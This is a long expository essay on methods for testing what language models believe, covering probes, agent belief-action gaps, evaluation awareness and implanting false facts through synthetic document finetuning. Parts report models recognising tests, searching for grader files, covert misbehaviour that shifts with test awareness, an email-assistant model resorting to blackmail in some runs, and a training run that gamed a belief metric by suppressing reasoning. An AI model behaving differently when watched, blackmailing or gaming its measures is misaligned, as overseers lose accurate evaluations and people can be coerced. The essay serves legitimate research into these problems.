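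Othello-GPT is still among the clearest cases of a model using a representation that a probe has found. It is also an easy case, because the legal moves follow from the board and predicting them is the model's only task. But the board doesn't fully explain how the model finds legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the full board, perhaps by a simpler method that works when few squares are empty.

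Other researchers described scenes in ordinary language. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that the current properties of things in a text could be read from two models' activations, and that editing the activations predictably changed what the models wrote next. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) gave a model with 13 billion parameters passages such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." and asked it which country each person lived in.

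The same four names would appear if Alice lived in Peru, so detecting them isn't enough to tell where she lives. Feng and colleagues therefore used one set of probes to detect people, countries, jobs and foods, and then looked for a part of the activations that marks which words belong together. When they swapped this part between two people and left the rest unchanged, the model answered as if the two had swapped countries.

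These probes could recover the facts of a scene even when the model's answers were wrong. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite." before a simple passage, the model's answers gave a fully correct description of only 7% of scenes, down from 100%, but the probes did so for 98%. The model was following the instruction when it answered wrongly, so this result provides little evidence about hidden beliefs. A second experiment, in which Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer wrongly about Spanish passages, is more informative. After the training, the model's answers got none of the facts right, but the probes' list of facts still overlapped substantially with the true list, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

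In ordinary conditions, the probes were less reliable than the model's own answers. For scenes rewritten as short stories, the probes gave a fully correct description 55% of the time, compared with 93% for the model's answers to direct questions. The probes may also detect what a passage says rather than what the model accepts as true. To check this, a tester could add that the passage comes from a form on which Alice lied about her address, and see whether the probes still indicate that she lives in Laos.

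### A grid with a key and a door

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what a model represents, reports and does in the same small world, a 9×9 grid drawn in text with walls, a goal, a key and a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it and can then go through the door. It can stand on 39 cells, and there are 142 possible states, each made up of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open.

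The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. At each step it received the whole current grid and a line stating whether it had the key, but no record of its earlier moves. It wrote out its reasoning and then chose left, right, up or down. Okcu and colleagues analysed 200 attempts containing 3,194 decisions.

They trained separate probes for position, key and door, and combined the outputs into a probability for each possible state. They did this twice, once with activations from the end of the input, before any reasoning, and once with activations from the end of the reasoning, just before the move. For the first set, they also made the model choose a move immediately.

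Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's goals from its choices, by giving each state a value so that the model's moves tended to lead to states with higher values. They could then calculate how good each move looked, given the state the probes indicated:

expected value of a move = Σ (probability of each state) × (value of the state the move leads to from there)

belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move the model made

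Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.7 that the agent is in cell A and 0.3 that it is in cell B, and only two moves are worth considering.

| Move | Value if in A | Value if in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 3.8 − 2.6 = 1.2. If it moves up, the gap is 0. This is true even if the model is really in B, where moving up is a mistake, because the gap measures only whether a move fits the decoded belief.

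Uncertainty about the state separately reduces the expected value. An agent that knew its cell would move up in A and right in B, for an expected value of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7. That is 0.9 more than the best single move, so knowing the state is worth 0.9. An agent that moves right without knowing its cell loses 2.1 in total, 1.2 from not choosing the best single move and 0.9 from not knowing the state.

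| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Exact position decoded correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Decoded position at most one step away | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Key decoded correctly | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door decoded correctly | 100% | 88.6% |

The first three rows are averages over all decisions, and the other rows come from states the probes hadn't been trained on. After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, although the decoded position was much less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without giving the model a more precise estimate of its position.

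Part of the fall in the gap could come from the loss of precision. If the probes in the example gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each, both moves would have an expected value of 3. The gap for moving right would drop from 1.2 to 0, although neither the move nor the values had changed, and the value of knowing the state would rise from 0.9 to 1.5. The real results show the same pattern. In the states new to the probes, the total expected loss fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

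The estimated values are also rough. They predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. A large gap could therefore mean that the researchers misjudged the model's goals. The lower precision after reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean that the model had lost track of its position, since the last few words before a move may reflect the move more than the agent's position.

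### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model 38 questions directly, in separate runs with the same grid. Some were about the present, such as whether the agent had the key, whether the cell to its left was a wall, and which row and column it was in. Others were about what would happen if the agent moved in a certain direction.

In 33 states chosen for studying failures, the model correctly answered 93.9% of the questions about adjacent walls and 67.4% of those about whether the key was adjacent. Taking the most common of ten answers raised both figures to 97%. In another set of 15 states, the model answered every question about walls correctly, while probes on the activations from the original decisions were correct 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

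In three cases, the model moved towards a blocked cell but, when asked, correctly reported that the cell was blocked. These cases come from a set of only 13 decisions that the researchers selected mainly to study failures, so they don't show how common the problem is. The question may also have led the model to check a wall that it had overlooked when it chose its move.

The rest of the study provides broader evidence that bad moves often don't come from false beliefs about the grid. In a subset of 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues asked the model about four adjacent cells, the key and the door after each sentence of its reasoning. The model's favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The favoured move switched from good to bad 161 times, and all six answers remained correct in 66 of those cases. But a belief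 about something else, such as the best route around a wall, could have changed without affecting these answers.

Dispositionalists can accommodate such cases fairly easily. Someone who knows that the kitchen bin has moved may still walk to the old spot. Most of their other dispositions fit the new location, so we would say they know where it is but acted out of habit. The model's correct answers about the wall are some evidence that it has the belief, and the bad move is some evidence against it. A dispositionalist would want to see what the model does in many similar positions before deciding.

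Interpretationists have more trouble when a model says a wall is there and then moves into it, because the move doesn't serve any obvious goal. They could say that the model believes the wall is there but occasionally acts irrationally, which is reasonable if the belief predicts most of its other moves. If the model moved into walls as often as into open cells, its answers would be poor grounds for attributing the belief. Representationalists can say that the model had the information but didn't use it, though they would have to show that the information was present when the model chose its move, not only when it was asked about the wall.

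Okcu and colleagues tried to control the model's moves by pushing its activations in a direction associated with a particular move. This produced the move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. The result looks quite different from the Othello one, but they edited activations linked to the choice of move, not the representation of the agent's position. A closer counterpart to flipping an Othello disc would be to make the model represent itself as one cell further left, then see whether it avoids the walls around that cell.

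### Keeping track of changing surroundings

The agent in the grid received an up-to-date map at every step, but many agents have to remember what they saw earlier and work out what has changed since. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests this with descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by operations that change the boxes' contents. It probed Llama 3.1 70B and found no consistent representation of all the boxes together at the final token.

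That isn't evidence that the model has no belief about any particular box. It may work out the contents of a box only when a question or task requires it, much as people can say how many windows their home has without having memorized the number. Scores in such tests should be compared with a suitable baseline. If the text mentions 21 objects and each box holds three, a probe that always returns "not in this box" is right about 18 of the objects for each box, or 86%.

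*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies agents that can check their surroundings before they act. The agent runs on GPT-4o mini and keeps a written record of facts that can change during the task, such as where an object is, whether a door is open and whether a tool is available. At each step, the agent can either act or look up the current value of one fact, so each lookup uses a step it could have spent on the task. The researchers score the final record by the share of entries that match the world.

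Song and Cai's method, EnvProbe, selects which fact to check by adding four scores: the fact's importance to the task, how much the next action depends on it, the time since the agent last checked it, and the agent's stated uncertainty about it. Song and Cai removed parts of this total to see which mattered most in an environment where tools depend on one another.

| Scores used to choose what to check | Accuracy of the final record |
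|---|---|
| All four | 0.431 |
| All except importance to the task | 0.271 |
| All except relevance to the next action | 0.310 |
| All except time since the last check | 0.405 |
| All except stated uncertainty | 0.488 |
| Importance and relevance only | 0.491 |

The facts most worth checking were therefore those that the task or the next action depended on. Using the agent's stated uncertainty made the record less accurate, probably because an agent that relies on it won't check false beliefs it holds confidently. But leaving out stated uncertainty reduced the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%.

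These results are tentative. In the appendix, Song and Cai report that none of EnvProbe's checks in the same environment corrected a wrong entry, so it is unclear why the record improved. They attribute the zero to limitations in how they scored that environment. On tasks about locations and routes, EnvProbe's accuracy was 0.341, but an agent that never checked anything scored 0.387 in another comparison.

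It is sensible to ask an agent about facts that its next action depends on, because the tester can then compare its answer with what it does. Suppose an agent is about to fetch a drill from a cupboard. The tester would do better to ask whether the cupboard is locked than what colour it is, because an agent that believes the cupboard is locked should go for the key first.

Suppose the agent locks the cupboard and a colleague later unlocks it without telling the agent. We should expect the agent to believe the cupboard is still locked, as with the travel assistant's out-of-date timetable. Song and Cai's measure, however, would count "locked" as an error. The tester should therefore keep two answer keys, one for the current state of the world and one for the state the agent's evidence supports.

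### The date, the tools and the test itself

Questions about a model's own situation can work in the same way if the tester controls the relevant part of it. To test a belief about the date, the tester can put a date in the instructions and ask whether a passport that expires in June 2026 is still valid. If the input gives no date and the model's training text ends in March 2026, the current date is probably months later, because developers take time to release a model and people then use it for a while. A model that treats March 2026 as the current date makes a mistake that a sensible reader of the same evidence could avoid.

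Besides connecting and disconnecting a search tool, the tester can make the tool return an error. The model should believe it can search until it sees the error. It should then try something else or tell the user.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024, contains more than 13,000 questions that test what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Some ask a model to recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour or judge whether a text comes from a test or from real use. Others give instructions that a model can follow only by using facts about itself, which makes it harder to succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. All 16 models tested scored above chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Chat models did better than their base models on this dataset, but not on general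 knowledge. Post-training therefore seems to teach models about their situation, or at least what to say about it.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues studied whether models can recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats.

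If a tester asks a model "Is this a test?", the right answer is always yes. Asking about old transcripts avoids this problem because some of them were not tests. But a model can recognise the style of a benchmark in someone else's conversation without having considered whether its own conversation is a test.

### When the question suggests the answer

People rarely ask a chatbot whether they are testing it, so the question itself is evidence of a test. Suppose a model's credence that it is being tested is 0.1 before the question. Suppose also that this question comes up in 20% of tests but only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. After reading it, a rational credence would be

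(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.96

The figures are invented, but any large difference between the two rates has a similar effect. The model could sincerely and correctly report a belief it didn't have a moment earlier.

The effect is less serious for a score like AUROC, which stays the same if the question makes a model more suspicious of every transcript without changing how it ranks them. A score of 0.83 is therefore good evidence that a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked. It doesn't show how often the model suspects a test without being asked, or what probability it would give.

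Researchers can avoid the question by looking for unprompted remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo Research, reports that the rate of such remarks rises from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models also searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. Counting remarks will miss suspicions that a model doesn't write down, so a low rate is weak evidence that it has none. A high rate could partly reflect a habit learned in training.

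Some evidence suggests that these remarks affect behaviour. When the Apollo researchers removed reasoning about being tested, covert misbehaviour became more common, and when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript, it became less common. Hobbhahn considers this consistent with the models caring, at least to some extent, about whether they are being tested. But inserted text can also influence a model by suggesting what to do. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the grid agent's reasoning saying that a different move was correct, the agent switched to it in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it favoured its current move. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases. Experiments on test awareness would benefit from a similar control, such as an equally long inserted remark about who wrote the task.

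Probes also let a tester avoid asking the model whether it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a linear probe for test awareness and uses it to steer open-weight models towards or away from that awareness while monitoring their behaviour on safety tasks. A probe adds nothing to the conversation, but it needs labelled examples of tests and real use, which often differ in format. A probe trained on exam questions and ordinary chats might only detect multiple-choice options. To check, the tester could try it on real students' requests for help with multiple-choice homework and on tests written like casual messages.

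Many other questions have a milder version of the same problem. "Is there a bug in this function?" suggests that there may be one, and "Is the cell to your left a wall?" directs attention to that cell. Asking in a separate copy of the conversation prevents the question from influencing what the model does next, but the question can still influence the answer. The tester can reduce this influence by asking about several things at once, or by asking something an ordinary user might want to know. For instance, after an agent emails a customer through a simulated account, the tester could ask when the customer is likely to read the email. An agent that thinks the account is fake has a reason to say that no customer will read it, even though the question doesn't mention tests.

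## Planting a belief and testing whether it took hold

Researchers can try to plant a new belief in a model and see which questions reveal it. Suppose they train a model to accept that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). If its answer to a question doesn't change, either the belief did not take hold or the question can't detect it. Comparing several kinds of question and several ways of planting the claim helps researchers tell which. False claims are the most useful, because truth, popular opinion and the model's earlier training all support the other answer.

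The comparison also needs a model told to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F, which should say so without believing it. If it answers a question the same way as the model with the implanted belief, that question alone can't show belief.

### Three ways to implant a fact

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted facts one at a time, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted 24 facts by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

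| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training text ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after it ends | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

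At least one of the later events on the list, the June 2025 shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, really happened. That matters less than it would in an ordinary test, because the model had no earlier information about these events.

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. A bare claim leaves too much open. If gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for instance, does the length of the year change? They then used three methods:

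1. **Prompting.** Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 20 persuasive sets of opening instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the set that worked best.
2. **Editing the weights.** A program called AlphaEdit finds a layer that links a subject to an answer, such as the best baking temperature to 350°F, and changes the weights so that the subject leads to 450°F instead.
3. **Synthetic document finetuning (SDF).** A language model generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact to be true. The researchers trained Llama to predict this text, as in pretraining, along with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document, so that the model would be less inclined to bring up the fact everywhere else.

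### From direct questions to debate

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from ordinary pretraining. A deep belief affects related tasks, survives scrutiny, and has an internal representation like that of other things the model takes to be true. For the cake claim, the behavioural tests look like this:

| Kind of question | What the tester asks for | A sign of the belief |
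|---|---|---|
| Direct | The right temperature for a cake | 450°F |
| Practical task | Code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe | The code or recipe uses 450°F |
| Causal consequence | Safety rules for a commercial bakery | The rules assume ovens at 450°F |
| Rough estimate | A bakery's yearly budget for maintaining equipment | The calculation assumes ovens that run hotter and wear out sooner |
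| Critique | The false statements in a text that recommends 450°F | The model doesn't object to the temperature |
| Debate | A defence of 450°F against another model, over four turns | The model still defends it at the end |

Direct questions were poor at separating deep from shallow belief. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on paraphrases of a single description and others on many kinds of document, keeping the number of documents the same. Both groups did about equally well on direct questions, such as one asking for the oven temperature, but the models trained on varied documents did much better on practical tasks, consequences and estimates.

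These indirect questions also showed that editing the weights often changed only one aspect of a claim. But they did not distinguish prompting from SDF, because models with either treatment used most of the false facts in their work.

The prompted and SDF models did respond differently under pressure. Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment, with 59% against it. The researchers told each model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then gave the real result, while the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. SDF models also kept most of their false beliefs through critiques and debates, except for some of the egregious ones. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, a reasoning model mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still answered 450°F.

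The researchers also tested the shallow case by telling a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers. When a false answer would have caused real harm, it gave up the pretence much more readily than SDF models gave up subtle falsehoods and false accounts of past events. Friedman and Duede expect acceptance to vary with what is at stake, so this is good evidence that SDF produces something closer to belief than to acceptance.

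A model can believe something and still give it up when shown good evidence. Models trained on a false claim through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) often abandoned it when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. The unmodified model was about as easily swayed by search results that supported the falsehood, so this doesn't make the implanted beliefs shallow. A tester should therefore compare how well implanted facts and facts learned in pretraining hold up against contrary evidence.

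Another weakness of the scores on indirect questions is that they partly measure how readily a model brings up the false fact. Another Claude model judged the replies. For questions about consequences, its instructions were generally to count a reply that never mentions the false fact as a sign of the true belief. For estimates, they required specific evidence of the false claim. But someone who believes that cakes bake at 350°F could work out a bakery's maintenance budget without mentioning any temperature. One SDF model believed that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of some graduate programmes, it discussed this supposed discovery at length, which most people who believed it would not do.

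### Using a law and rejecting it

Under an inverse-cube law, doubling the distance between two objects would cut the gravitational force between them to an eighth instead of the actual quarter. The model with this implanted belief used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

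A tester who used only physics problems would have said that the model believed the false law, and one who used only the critique would have said that it didn't. On a dispositional account, the case is mixed. Alternatively, the model may have accepted the law as a premise for solving problems while still representing it as false. Asking for a critique also suggests that something in the text is wrong, but this can't fully explain the result, because the same request usually didn't make the model reject more plausible falsehoods. To control for this suggestion, a tester could add an ordinary error to the text, such as a wrong date for Newton's birth, and see whether the model objects to the date, the law or both.

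Plausibility made a large difference throughout. On most measures, the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in a two-way choice explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted this less well. When implanting a belief to test other methods, it is therefore better to choose a claim that the model already gives some probability.

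### What the probes detected

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. They counted an implantation as successful only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the corresponding true claim as false. By this measure, both prompting and SDF worked for most facts, but not the most egregious ones. The probe therefore failed to detect the difference between the two methods that a single line of instructions had exposed. It may detect what a model is treating as true in the current text, whether or not the model would maintain that claim when challenged.

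In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and also used 20 subjects they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. Because half of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting traces of synthetic documents.

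The probe still classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were all five events dated after the end of the model's training text and three of the five dated before it, which the probe could not distinguish from ordinary knowledge. Its success with the others doesn't establish that the model disbelieved them, because the probe's direction partly reflected whether something was normal or unusual, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does.

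### One model for any false fact

SDF requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that believes whatever fact appears between two tags in its opening instructions. Each training example put a fact between the tags, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. The researchers then inserted facts the model had never seen in training.

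The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen facts, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) had a belief rate of 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase in the number of facts after that added about 0.1.

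On questions about causal consequences and estimates, the model did nearly as well as models that had received SDF on the particular fact. It did less well on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt far more often. When a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted the fact, the model kept to it in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original model and more than 47% for models with SDF on that fact.

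Some of the successes look doubtful. In one of the sample responses that the paper counted as belief without citation, the prompt contained the false claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the question asked how many years separated Facebook's founding from Python's creation "based on this account". The model's reasoning used the date "as per the given account". This is a sensible way to answer a hypothetical question, so it is little evidence of belief. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it seems mostly to have treated them as instructions.

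To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activations in a middle layer are making more likely. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". At the end of the tagged fact, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones, while the trained model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. Models with ordinary SDF averaged 0.006 for their own implanted fact and 0.32 for facts implanted in other models. This is good evidence that the readout can detect an implanted belief.

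The falsity-word readout is weaker evidence about the model trained on tags. When the researchers put false statements in the instructions without tags, the original model averaged 1.74 falsity words, but the trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34. Training had apparently lowered the count even for statements the models had no reason to accept. Before a further stage of training, the readout also failed to predict which facts the model would defend against pushback, with an AUROC of 0.47.

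### Training a model to pass the test

In that further stage, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward the model whenever it acted on a false fact without mentioning the tags or the instructions. The belief rate rose further and matched ordinary SDF on some tests. But they warn that the belief rate is harder to trust after this stage, because they had trained the model on almost exactly what the rate measures.

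A model can earn this reward either by coming to believe the fact or by going along with it and no longer saying where it came from, so a high score doesn't show that the model believes the fact. In one of their failed training runs, the model reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left it little room to mention the prompt.

Using different questions for training and testing is only a partial solution, because a habit of not citing the prompt can carry over to new questions. The pushback results are slightly better evidence, since the reward didn't directly cover pushback. After reinforcement learning, the model kept to the fact under pushback in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. But training that rewards confident assertion might make a model concede less often without changing what it believes. Researchers who train against one kind of test should reserve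 quite different kinds for evaluation, such as the falsity readout or a task in which acting on a false belief leads to a worse result.

Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that their models believed facts about their own situation. For example, they told a model acting as an office email assistant that its mailbox was a real company account, partly to see whether this would affect evaluation awareness. The model resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with this fact between the tags and in 13 of 120 without it, which isn't a clear difference. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that the model believed the fact, because they measured only behaviour for these facts, and a model that was just going along with the prompt could behave the same way.

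### Pushing an answer from Paris to New York

Researchers can also change what a model represents during a single conversation, without training it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) set up conflicts between a right answer and a wrong one, such as Paris and New York for the capital of France, and followed both through the model's reasoning. They use "belief" to mean a representation that forms in response to the input and guides the reply, which need not be what the model holds to be true.

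To measure how strongly a model represents Paris, the researchers took its activations at one point in the reasoning and inserted them in place of x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, that point counted towards Paris. They averaged the results over many layers and positions and subtracted the corresponding figure for New York, so positive numbers in the table favour Paris.

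| Text added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| New York is a city | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The capital of France is New York | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
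| The same claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The researchers did the same with Winograd sentences, which require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen", "it" refers to the bee. Changing "wanted" to "had" makes "it" refer to the flower. Presenting the sentence as a teacher's words or as part of a satirical column shifted the balance between the two answers, but less than with the factual questions.

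To test whether the representations affect the output, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues intervened while the model was reasoning, adding activations for the answer it had not chosen. This moved the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, against 50% by chance. These figures include shifts too small to change the final answer, though the intervention did reverse some answers. Adding noise or unrelated representations had no similar effect.

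This is good evidence that the representations help determine the output, as Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires. It is much weaker evidence that they are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Telling Gemma to treat the user as authoritative moved the balance towards New York, but an instruction to defer to someone gives no reason to think they are right. A shop assistant who has to agree with every customer may have New York in mind without believing that it is the capital of France. The measure may therefore track the answer the model is about to give. A tester could check this by using the same prompt, then asking the model to book a flight for someone visiting the French parliament and seeing which city it chooses.

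### Whether implanted beliefs resemble ordinary ones

The main objection to all this work is that implanted beliefs may differ from those a model acquires in ordinary training. If so, the questions that best detect implanted beliefs may not be the best for detecting ordinary ones.

SDF can have effects that go well beyond the implanted claim. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used SDF after post-training, as researchers commonly do, to instil unusual behaviours in models. The models then became more inclined to treat unrelated fictional things as real, an effect the researchers call "reality drift". For instance, Qwen3-14B's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. A model that has become credulous in general may accept the implanted claim for that reason, so a tester should also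 ask about invented claims that were not in the documents.

Much of the damage seems to come from the order of training. Nutter and colleagues also trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model, a method they call grafting. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four implanted behaviours.

| | Unmodified | SDF after post-training | Grafting |
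|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the things invented in the documents are real | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Gap between that probability for real things and for unrelated made-up ones, in percentage points | 87 | 31 | 70 |
| Decisiveness of the model's preferences (out of 100) | 65 | 33 | 45 |

With five false facts, grafting implanted the claims slightly less strongly (scoring 82 rather than 93 out of 100) but avoided 73% of the reality drift on made-up things. In Nutter and colleagues' tests, the marker that Slocum and colleagues put before each document also helped, cutting the average probability assigned to unrelated made-up things being real from 59% to 28%. The damage in Slocum and colleagues' models may therefore have been smaller than the table suggests.

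Implanted facts may also be harder to apply. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report from their work at Apollo Research that models often recalled an implanted fact when asked directly, but the fact didn't affect their reasoning or actions on later tasks. This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' results on practical tasks, but some of those tasks included strong hints. The Fibonacci trading task, for example, included the observation that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. Højmark and Scheurer got models to use the facts more by making the documents resemble the test tasks. This helps produce a behaviour but makes the task a poorer test of belief, since the model may only have learned what to do in tasks of that kind. People also fail to apply things they know, so failing to use an implanted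 fact doesn't by itself make the belief unlike an ordinary one.

The way models learn from the documents is harder to reconcile with Lewis's rule, under which we attribute to a subject the beliefs we would have formed from the same evidence. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to each document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A sensible reader would have ignored the document's claim, but the notice weakened only the egregious beliefs. The original model could recognise the documents as false when asked, so it either didn't use this ability during training or learned the claims anyway. Ordinary pretraining may work in much the same way, which would make this a problem for applying Lewis's rule to language models generally.

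However, a probe trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from ordinary knowledge could not do so for the most plausible falsehoods. SDF models also gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although the synthetic documents were all in English. That is hard to explain if the models had only memorised English sentences.

The objection is therefore strong for claims like the inverse-cube law and fairly weak for plausible claims about events. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts as controls, and Nutter and colleagues trained on the documents before adding the effects of post-training. Using both methods with plausible claims would give a better comparison with ordinary beliefs, especially if the tester also matched the implanted facts with real ones that were about equally likely to have appeared in the pretraining data.
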